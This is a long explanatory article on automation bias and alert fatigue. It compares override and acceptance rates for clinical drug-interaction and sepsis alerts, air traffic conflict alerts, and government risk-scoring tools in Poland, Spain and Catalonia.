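In 2020, doctors at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, placed 92,272 drug orders and received 7,098 drug interaction alerts, about one for every 13 orders. They overrode 92% of the alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

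The doctors had already chosen the drug, so baseline agreement was probably close to zero and the 8% acceptance rate is a rough estimate of the alerts' influence. That is slightly more than the PSA's influence in Dane County, where the judge accepted most of the recommendations. The true influence may be smaller, because even without an alert, some doctors would have noticed the interaction themselves or had a call from a pharmacist.

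### The pooled override rate

In a November 2025 preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, with a 95% interval from 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

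The 95% interval describes uncertainty about the average across studies, not the range of rates that hospitals should expect. It narrows as researchers add studies, even if rates vary just as much between hospitals. Suppose half of all hospitals have an override rate of 65% and the other half 95%. With enough studies, a meta-analysis would put the average very close to 80%, although no hospital has a rate near that. The pooled figure is therefore a reasonable summary of the published studies but a poor forecast for any one hospital. A local rate of 60% or 95% is outside the interval but well within the range that researchers have observed.

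Some of the spread probably arises because studies count overrides differently, as in the Seoul emergency department. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 earlier reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* and defined an override as a dismissal, a limited response or no response at all. Hospitals also choose different drug pairs to warn about, so two hospitals with identical doctors could report quite different override rates.

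### Alert types and settings

Restricting alerts to the most dangerous drug interactions doesn't guarantee that doctors will accept them. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers initially accepted 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions. Alanazi and colleagues cite an older study in which doctors overrode 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts and 91.2% of drug-allergy alerts.

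Clinicians accept some other drug alerts far more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the rate barely changed over the five years. They overrode 4% of alerts in emergency care, 14% for hospital inpatients, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology.

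Much of this gap may come from differences between the patients rather than the specialties. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used this class of painkiller before, and the study's counts imply that they overrode 4% (37 of 949) for other patients. A rheumatologist may know that a patient has taken the drug for years without trouble, while an emergency doctor is more often prescribing it for the first time.

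Ray and colleagues argue that alert fatigue would explain overrides more convincingly if clinicians overrode every type of alert at a similar rate. By that test, the painkiller figures suggest that clinicians were responding to the individual patient rather than dismissing alerts automatically.

The blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease recommended a treatment instead of warning against one. When a primary-care doctor opened the chart of a patient with high blood pressure, the alert proposed starting a drug or raising its dose, along with a blood test. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that it fired 1,243 times in a trial at 15 clinics from February 2021 to February 2022. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6% to the next visit. Even when they placed an order from the alert, they usually didn't sign it there. They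 placed the blood test order after 28% of firings and signed about a third of those orders, so only about 9% of firings led directly to a signed test.

Yet the alert changed treatment. The trial randomly assigned doctors either to see the alerts or to have them run silently. Patients got care that matched the recommendations 49.9% of the time if their doctor saw the alerts and 34.6% if not, so seeing the alerts raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. Blood pressure also fell significantly more in patients whose doctors saw them. A doctor could override the alert, recheck the patient's blood pressure and then prescribe the recommended drug from the ordinary order screen. The alert log would record this as an override, even though the alert might have led to the prescription.

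### What the override reasons reveal

When clinicians override drug-interaction alerts, the reason they most often give is that they will do something later. This table compares the reasons given at the Medina hospital with those in a sample of 496 primary care overrides, reported in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013).

| Reason selected | Medina hospital, 2020 | Primary care |
|---|---|---|
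| Will monitor as recommended | 33% | 44% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 27% | 17% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 26% | 16% |
| Other | 1% | 20% |
| No reason selected | 13% | not listed |

The first two reasons, as worded, describe following the alert's advice. Doctors in Medina gave one of these reasons for 3,949 of their 6,551 overrides. They therefore disregarded between 37% of the alerts, if they always did what they promised, and 92%, if they never did. To find the actual share, someone would have to search the patients' records for the ECG, the blood test or the lower dose.

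"Will monitor" is also a convenient answer for a doctor who hasn't read the warning, because it sounds responsible and the software doesn't check whether the doctor follows through. Alanazi and colleagues largely accept these answers as true and conclude that the doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of most of these interactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that such reasons provide limited insight into alert fatigue. Their caution seems right, since careful and careless doctors would record the same code.

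"Patient has already tolerated the combination" is a more informative reason because a reviewer can check it in the record. "Other" is the least useful. The primary-care doctors chose it for 98 overrides and explained only 18 of them.

The kidney-disease alert had a different list of reasons. The most common was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which doctors chose after 23% of all firings. This is plausible, since a single high reading in a clinic can be misleading. Doctors who chose "remind me next visit" didn't have to give a reason, so some may have used that option just to get past the alert.

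Doctors also typed 98 comments, which are much easier to interpret than the codes. One doctor wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had previously caused the patient dangerous swelling. Another noted that the patient's readings at home were excellent. A third wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA, short for best practice advisory, is the record system's name for this kind of alert). The log records all three responses as overrides, although they describe different problems.

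### Why clinicians override so many alerts

American hospitals got drug-interaction alerts largely because of federal policy. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting certified electronic records. To qualify at the program's second stage, hospitals had to switch on checks for drug interactions and drug allergies. The share of hospitals with a certified system rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. Most alerts now come from vendors and are less tailored than earlier ones, which mostly came from hospitals that had built their own software and could adapt it to their patients.

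The people who choose which alerts to show have strong reasons to include too many. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between September 2023 and March 2024, seven of whom helped to design, approve or maintain alerts. One said that the hospital leaned toward the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another described colleagues' fear that without a pop-up, someone would miss a problem, a patient would come to harm, or the hospital's accreditor would cite them. Vendors similarly want a complete list of warnings so that nobody can fault them for leaving one out.

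The person who decided against an alert can be blamed if it turns out to be needed, whereas an unnecessary alert takes only a few seconds from each of many doctors. This also makes alerts hard to remove. At the Brigham, a team meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less, but the committees that requested those alerts often resist removing them. The hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts a month. The staff member who maintained the alerts considered a 20% acceptance rate really good, and the pooled override rate for drug interactions implies roughly that level of acceptance.

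Many alerts also lack context that the doctor has. In the study of very severe interactions, prescribers and the pharmacists who reviewed their orders both overrode more than 90% of two common types of alert. One appeared when a patient had prescriptions for two blood thinners within 14 days, even if the patient never took them at the same time. The other warned about two drugs that lengthen the QT interval, even if the patient's interval was normal or the doctor had already arranged a follow-up ECG. A clinician at the Brigham described a similar problem with opioids, which often cause itching. Staff had long ago recorded the itching as an allergy for some patients, so every new opioid order for them triggered a false allergy warning.

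Other alerts come up when clinicians can't usefully respond. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It appeared if the doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the sensible response was to close the alert and wait.

Dismissing an alert is also quick, and the doctor rarely sees any harm from it. Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, or one for about every 700 of these prescriptions. Only 49 of those effects were potentially serious, or one for about every 5,700 prescriptions. Doctors would presumably have prevented more by accepting more alerts, but dismissing any one alert would still usually cause no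 harm. Doctors respond differently when alerts are harder to dismiss. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the system intercepted 97% of problem prescriptions with mandatory alerts and 1% with reminders.

### Sepsis and deterioration warnings

Hospitals also use alerts to find patients who are getting worse. Many of these alerts are for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. Older versions apply fixed rules to vital signs and blood tests. For *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed trainee doctors at Penn State's hospital in March 2022 about a rule-based alert. It appeared whenever they opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria.

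Of the 80 trainees who knew the sepsis alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among the 67 who criticized the alert or the treatment advisor linked to it, 75% said the alert flagged patients who didn't have sepsis, and 69% said it flagged patients already getting treatment. Nearly nine in ten of the 67 supported a plan to turn the alert off temporarily. Only 14% of the trainees invited took the survey, and annoyed users may have been the most likely to respond.

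Machine-learning alerts use more of the patient's record to estimate risk, which could reduce false alarms. Clinicians' response rates to these alerts range from very low to very high. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives figures from the Yale health system for the Epic Sepsis Model, from the record-system vendor Epic, and eCART, a deterioration score that AgileMD sells. The table also includes TREWS, a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins, and an automated warning system for maternity patients described in *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System*. The maternity system applies set criteria instead of machine learning.

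| Tool | Period | Recorded response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, Yale | January–October 2023 | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |
| eCART, Yale | Undated | Nurses completed a sepsis screen, a "worry assessment" or both | Over 90% |
| TREWS, five Johns Hopkins hospitals | April 2018–March 2020 | Doctor or other prescriber recorded an assessment | 89% |
| Maternity warnings | 2019–2020 | Nurse acknowledged the alert | Over 99% |

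None of these is an acceptance rate in the sense used for drug alerts. Clinicians assessed 89% of the patients whom TREWS flagged but confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they assessed, so they agreed with about a third of all alerts. The maternity nurses acknowledged nearly every warning, but the warnings may have had only a modest influence on care. In 52% of cases, the nurses recorded that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way. In another 28%, they said they would notify a doctor, which is the response most likely to have changed the patient's care.

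The contrast within Yale is hard to interpret. The Epic alert fired over 140,000 times in ten months, while the health system tracked whether staff responded to eCART promptly and finished the required steps. Nurses may answer a warning reliably because their managers check, regardless of how accurate they think it is. The eCART figure also comes from the tool's vendor. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) attributes the 13% to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the Epic model's failures. Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the tools differed in other ways.

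Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. They measured its accuracy but not how clinicians responded. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The new version was better at every site, but a doctor with perfect judgment would still have disagreed with 74% to 87% of its flags.

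A wrong flag can be dangerous if staff follow it automatically. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis flag for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure in a Nevada emergency department. She was on dialysis, so the intravenous fluid that doctors routinely give for sepsis could have harmed her, and a clinician intervened.

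## Do more alerts make clinicians ignore them?

Field data suggest that alert fatigue is real but explains only part of clinicians' high override rates, because clinicians also choose which alerts to ignore. Researchers often blame fatigue for these rates, including the four in five for drug interaction alerts. But a doctor may dismiss most sepsis flags because she is worn out by them or because she is right about the patients, and the override rate would be the same in both cases.

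### Rival explanations

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which a doctor receives more alerts than they have the time or attention to sort through and dismisses useful ones along with the rest. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as the doctor gets used to it. People who approve an AI agent's commands all day may become less vigilant in the same way.

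Doctors could also have high override rates without having become less attentive. A doctor who has learned that an alert is nearly always irrelevant can reasonably dismiss it at a glance.

| Observation | Overload | Desensitization | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| More alerts in one visit | Acceptance falls | Little immediate change | Acceptance falls only if the extra alerts are less useful |
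| Months of use | No change unless the load grows | Acceptance keeps falling | Acceptance may fall while doctors learn what the alert is worth, then levels off |
| Different types of alert | Acceptance falls for all types | Acceptance is lowest for the most familiar types | Acceptance depends on how useful each type is |
| Correct alerts | Doctors miss more of them | Doctors miss more of them | Doctors still act on most of them |

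More than one of these explanations may apply in the same hospital. The evidence described in the last row would best distinguish fatigue from good judgment, but few studies establish which alerts were correct.

### A million reminders in New York

Ancker and colleagues tested for overload and desensitization using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary-care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested orders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

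Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16%, and those below it accepted 27%. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. At those rates, a clinician with three reminders per visit would accept an average of 0.60 reminders per visit, and a clinician with four would accept 0.56, so the fourth reminder would not increase the number accepted. Overload would produce this pattern, but so would having time for only one extra task per visit, even if clinicians read every reminder carefully.

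About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and nearly a third of the drug alerts, repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. They may have been too overloaded to reconsider, or had no reason to change their minds. Ancker and colleagues assumed that repeats were usually uninformative because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand.

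Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted reminders and drug alerts at about the same rate as their colleagues. This is limited evidence against the idea that overload makes clinicians ignore alerts, because annual visits partly measure how many days someone works. A part-time doctor with 800 visits a year could have busier days than a full-time doctor with 2,000. The records also had no information about time pressure or interruptions.

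However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as how many drugs the patients take. Unmeasured factors could also explain their main findings, since they compared different clinicians with each other and did not change the number of alerts that anyone received.

The drug alerts were a poor test of either kind of fatigue because acceptance was already too low to fall much further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of them and doctors 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjustment for patient complexity. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology. If so, they would have learned more from the alerts and had better reason to follow them.

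To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues looked at six reminders the health centers introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and many patients who came in late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they could have become desensitized to reminders in general before any of the new ones appeared.

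Earlier findings on alert overload are mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential 2006 review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a small study in which experts read patients' charts to find inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor linked to these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts on screen at the same time. This is better evidence of overload than a low acceptance rate, because doctors should have followed the alerts they inappropriately overrode.

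### Alerts over months and years

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find that doctors responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. They recorded how 178 doctors responded over 36 weeks to alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and about 35% at the end, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The response rate fell by 2.7% of its value every two weeks before it stabilized. Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%.

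Desensitization would explain this, but the alerts may also have become less useful. As doctors referred their suitable patients and learned who didn't qualify, fewer of the remaining alerts would have been worth acting on. This could be why referrals fell faster than responses. Doctors were still answering a third of the alerts but perhaps finding few new patients to refer.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no such decline for the gene-guided painkiller alerts. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them in every year from 2020 to 2024, while the number of alerts rose from 413 in 2021 to 612 in 2024. But a few hundred alerts a year is very few for a whole health system, so most clinicians probably saw them too rarely to get used to them. The health system also turned the alerts off in surgical areas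 in April 2023, so the later figures cover a different mix of clinicians.

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) gives stronger evidence of fatigue. It followed 418 doctors at the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) through 55,649 visits from September 2017 to February 2021. If a questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, an alert appeared in the patient's record without interrupting the doctor. The study counted it as a response if the doctor added a diagnosis, opened a link to guidance, or recorded that treatment or a referral was under way.

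For more than a year, doctors responded to 50% to 60% of the alerts each month. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade that November and the pandemic the following spring.

Murad and colleagues also counted how many reminders of any kind each doctor had seen in the 90 days before the visit and adjusted for differences between doctors and patients.

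| Reminders seen in previous 90 days | Adjusted response rate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

The number of other reminders in the same visit mattered less. The response rate was 35% with no other reminders and 30% with three or more. Murad and colleagues found similar results when they compared each doctor's visits only with that doctor's other visits, so the results don't simply reflect less responsive doctors receiving more reminders.

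These doctors apparently became less responsive to reminders in general, rather than tiring of the depression alert itself, which they had answered at a steady rate for over a year. This could be desensitization, but it could also be a more rational response. If most of the reminders in one part of the screen are useless, a busy doctor may sensibly stop looking there and so miss a useful alert.

Murad and colleagues did not adjust for the date, and the number of reminders rose over the same months that responses fell, so some other gradual change could have contributed to the decline. They also counted only clicks inside the alert, so they would have missed treatment doctors started from the ordinary order screen, as with the kidney-disease alert.

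### Choosing what to ignore

Few researchers have said what would count as alert fatigue. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one gave a measurable definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. That assumes more alerts cause more fatigue, which is the question here. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

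Ray and colleagues treat similar override rates across all types of alert as a sign of fatigue. Clinicians who override alerts this way should make the most mistakes with the type that is most often relevant. If the rates differ widely, clinicians are probably still judging which alerts matter, though perhaps badly.

Ray and colleagues discuss a study of outpatient prescribers in the Boston area. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that the prescribers overrode 52% of more than 157,000 alerts, and were most likely to override those about substitute drugs, age, kidney function and allergies. Drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues infer that the prescribers may have underestimated how serious drug interactions in particular are. Making the severe interaction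 alerts look more serious could correct that mistake, but showing fewer interaction alerts might not.

If doctors override some types of alert more often than others, that is evidence of selective judgment, but it doesn't rule out fatigue. A tired doctor may still notice a red warning about an allergy and miss a line of gray text about a blood test. Similarly high override rates across all types don't prove fatigue either, because an attentive doctor will also override most alerts of every type if most are irrelevant.

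Clinicians can also be highly selective within a single type of alert. They rarely overrode the painkiller alerts for patients new to these drugs. For other patients, they accepted 71% of the alerts if the last painkiller order was more than 409 days old and 25% if it was more recent. The analysts chose the 409-day cutoff because it separated accepted alerts from overridden ones, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It is unclear whether clinicians were right to override alerts for patients with recent orders. Slow breakdown of these drugs can contribute to stomach bleeding after long use, so a patient who has been fine for a year may still be at risk.

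The UCLA doctors were selective as well as fatigued. They responded more often when the questionnaire indicated more severe depression, and less often when the patient already had a depression diagnosis on file. So when a hospital's doctors ignore alerts, both fatigue and judgment may be involved.

Ray and colleagues propose a better way to measure fatigue, by looking for a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, after adjusting for other causes. Dismissing an irrelevant alert would count as appropriate, so a low acceptance rate alone would not be evidence of fatigue. They have not tested the measure, and it would require someone to review a sample of alerts regularly.

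The ordinary override rate can fall even if clinicians pay no more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 of 50, so the override rate would fall from 93% to 86% even though they treated each remaining alert as before.

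### When ignoring an alert makes sense

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous infection. An alert catches 9 of them and flags 10% of the 990 patients who don't have it, which is 99 false alarms. Only 9 of its 108 warnings, or one in 12, are correct. The alert classifies 90% of patients correctly, but a doctor who dismissed every warning would be right 11 times out of 12.

If checking a warning takes two minutes, the doctor spends 216 minutes to find 9 sick patients, or 24 minutes for each. That is worthwhile if early treatment could save a life, but not if the alert concerns a routine test that can wait until the next visit. A clinician interviewed by Khan and Schnipper said false positives are tolerable "for things that are more serious".

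An alert's usefulness depends on both its true share and how many of the true cases are new to the doctor. If the doctor already knew about eight of the nine infected patients, those 216 minutes would turn up only one new case, even though the alert would be just as accurate. This is why trainees at Penn State could object both to sepsis alerts for patients without sepsis and to correct alerts for patients already in treatment.

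Ignoring most warnings is safe only if the doctor can tell which ones matter. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. A doctor who checked one in 12 warnings at random would find fewer than one of the nine infected patients on average. The doctor's override rate would look reasonable, but the alert would have almost no benefit.

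Doctors learn to recognize alerts quickly. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia between August 2024 and March 2025. Many identified alerts by their titles, colors or layout, and didn't feel fatigued by the ones they handled this way. One put it as "it's an ECG one, cancel". Others found alerts tiring because they tried to read and interpret them. Quick dismissals are therefore not a reliable sign of fatigue, and doctors who read alerts carefully may still be fatigued.

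Ignoring an alert for a good reason can still turn into a bad habit. One doctor recalled reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards remembering only that it wasn't relevant, not which drugs it mentioned. If the next alert of that kind involves a more dangerous pair of drugs, the doctor may not notice. Some of the doctors said they paid more attention after making a mistake, but that the habit was likely to return. It is hard to separate desensitization from reasonable judgment here because the doctor's original reason for ignoring the alert was sound.

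### False alarms in air traffic control

Air traffic control is a more direct test of whether false alarms make people miss true ones, because radar records show where the aircraft went. Controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon be too close together, and a low-altitude warning when an aircraft may be too near the ground.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities. For aircraft flying between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings. Around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. None of these non-responses led to an operational error, such as aircraft getting closer than the rules allow. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they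 had acted before the alert 67% of the time.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were a nuisance, giving the controller no useful information. They based this partly on what the controllers did, so the estimate can't independently show that controllers were right to ignore the alerts. The absence of operational errors is more reassuring, although such errors are rare enough that a sample of this size could easily contain none. They warned that so many unnecessary alerts might desensitize controllers, and urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make reducing them a top priority.

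*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar data on 495 conflict alerts to examine whether false alerts make controllers ignore alerts. It classed 45% of the alerts as false, with rates at individual centers from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or took longer to respond. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, which suggests that they were watching the traffic and using the software as a backup.

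This response looks reasonable, and Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA didn't need to change the alert formulas substantially. But their study covered only five centers, according to a conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so it could have missed a modest effect. The false-alarm rates were also lower than in some other places. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace over 11 months as false. Controllers there could have worked for months without seeing a true alert, so the American results may not apply to them.

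After the 2025 midair collision near Washington, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to American conflict alert systems, AVweb reports. This doesn't show that false alarms contributed to the crash, but it means the 2009 conclusion about whether the alerts work well enough isn't final.

Hospital staff may be less able than air traffic controllers to ignore false alarms safely. A controller can usually see both aircraft before the software reacts, while a nurse with several patients may have no other sign that one is deteriorating. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Some staff turned alarms off, and some ignored them, including ones that could have signaled that a patient was getting worse.

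## Where do officials accept almost every recommendation?

Police officers in Spain and job-center staff in Poland kept about 95% or more of their software's recommendations. New York judges followed between 30% and 83% of recommendations for release, depending on the charge, and clinicians follow about a fifth of drug-interaction alerts. The police and job-center staff may have had reasons other than trust to accept the recommendations. Most had made no decision of their own before the software produced one, and they had often typed in the answers it used. Some had to explain themselves only if they disagreed.

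| Tool | What it recommends | Reported acceptance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | One of three groups for an unemployed person | Over 96% | Abolished in June 2019 |
| VioGén, Spain | A risk level for a victim of domestic violence | 95%, from a 2014 study | In use, overhauled in January 2025 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | A risk level for a prisoner | "The great majority" | In use, with an update planned for 2025 |
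| IPIC, UK Home Office | The next enforcement action in an immigration case | No known figure | In use in 2025 |

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Profile I gave access mainly to job placement. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidized jobs, while those in profile III were not eligible for any regular program.

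*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how the sorting worked. A caseworker interviewed the person and completed a 24-question questionnaire. The software already held the answers to eight questions, such as age and education, and the caseworker chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, with more points meaning that the person would be harder to employ. The software added up the points for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied the totals by set coefficients, and compared the results with fixed boundaries to recommend a profile. The caseworker could accept that profile without giving a reason, but had to justify choosing a different one.

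Accounts of the scheme often report that staff changed under 1% of the recommended profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports under 4%. Both figures can be true, but it is safer to conclude that staff kept more than 96%.

The caseworkers had little reason to object. Job centers were short of staff, and the ministry kept the formula secret, although it gave the staff a handbook with step-by-step instructions. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the central authorities had also promoted the tool as objective, in contrast with the staff's "subjective" judgment. A better profile might not have helped the unemployed person anyway. In 2011, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people got a place in any program, and the reform didn't secure more money. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* describes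 profiling as becoming routine over time.

These conditions fit the argument of *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool. *How Context Matters* finds that policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how well caseworkers could oversee the recommendations. It criticizes earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on software.

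Accuracy is a poor explanation for the high acceptance rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry hadn't tried to make the tool predict people's chances of finding work. Instead, it adjusted the formula until about 60% of people fell into profile II and 20% into each of the others. The law required help appropriate to each person's needs, and neither parliament nor the public knew about these quotas.

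In 2015, the ministry changed the proportions to 15–70–15, which it estimated would change the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. This allows a rough test of whether caseworkers accepted the profiles because they agreed with them. If caseworkers had a firm view of each person, they would have disagreed with either the old or the new profile for everyone in that 10%, so they should have corrected at least 5% of profiles under one of the two versions. They corrected fewer than 4% overall, which makes it doubtful that they had such firm views, although the first version lasted only about a year and may have had a higher rate. Many people near a boundary could also reasonably have gone into either group.

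The low correction rate also leaves out disagreements that caseworkers settled before the software made a recommendation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that some caseworkers influenced the result through the answers they entered. One question asked what the person was able to do to improve their chances of finding work, and under the ministry's handbook, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" counted as a good sign. A caseworker who wanted to keep someone out of profile III could pick a more favorable answer without justifying it, then accept the resulting profile. The log would record agreement, even though the caseworker had in effect chosen the profile.

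Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation listed the types of personal data that the tool used, and the constitution required them to be in an act of parliament. The ruling was not about whether caseworkers checked the profiles.

### Risk ratings in Spain and Catalonia

A Spanish police officer who handles a report of domestic violence asks the victim a series of questions and enters the answers into VioGén, software that rates her risk of further abuse. The rating determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her occasionally, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

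AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, gives the same figure. So does an entry in the AI Incident Database, according to which officers raise the rating in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. All three probably repeat one old measurement. They describe officers raising the rating but never lowering it. If officers couldn't lower it, the 95% includes every case where they thought the rating was too high.

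A higher rating creates more protection work for a busy police force, and an officer who leaves the rating alone can point to the software if something goes wrong. This may explain why officers don't raise ratings often, even though they could be blamed if a woman with a low rating is attacked, the same fear that makes judges wary of lenient advice. According to the database entry, officers may also lack clear instructions on when to step in. Worried officers may also record the victim's answers in a way that produces a higher rating, leaving them nothing to correct.

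Outsiders can't easily check whether the ratings deserved this level of acceptance. The Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to allow an external audit, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation. In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version drops the lowest rating, so every woman is now rated at least low-risk, and the 2014 figure may no longer apply.

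The evidence is thinner still for Catalonia, where all prisons use RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Staff make the final decision on matters such as parole, but their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This doesn't show how much the tool influenced them, because there is no figure for how often they would have reached the same evaluation without it.

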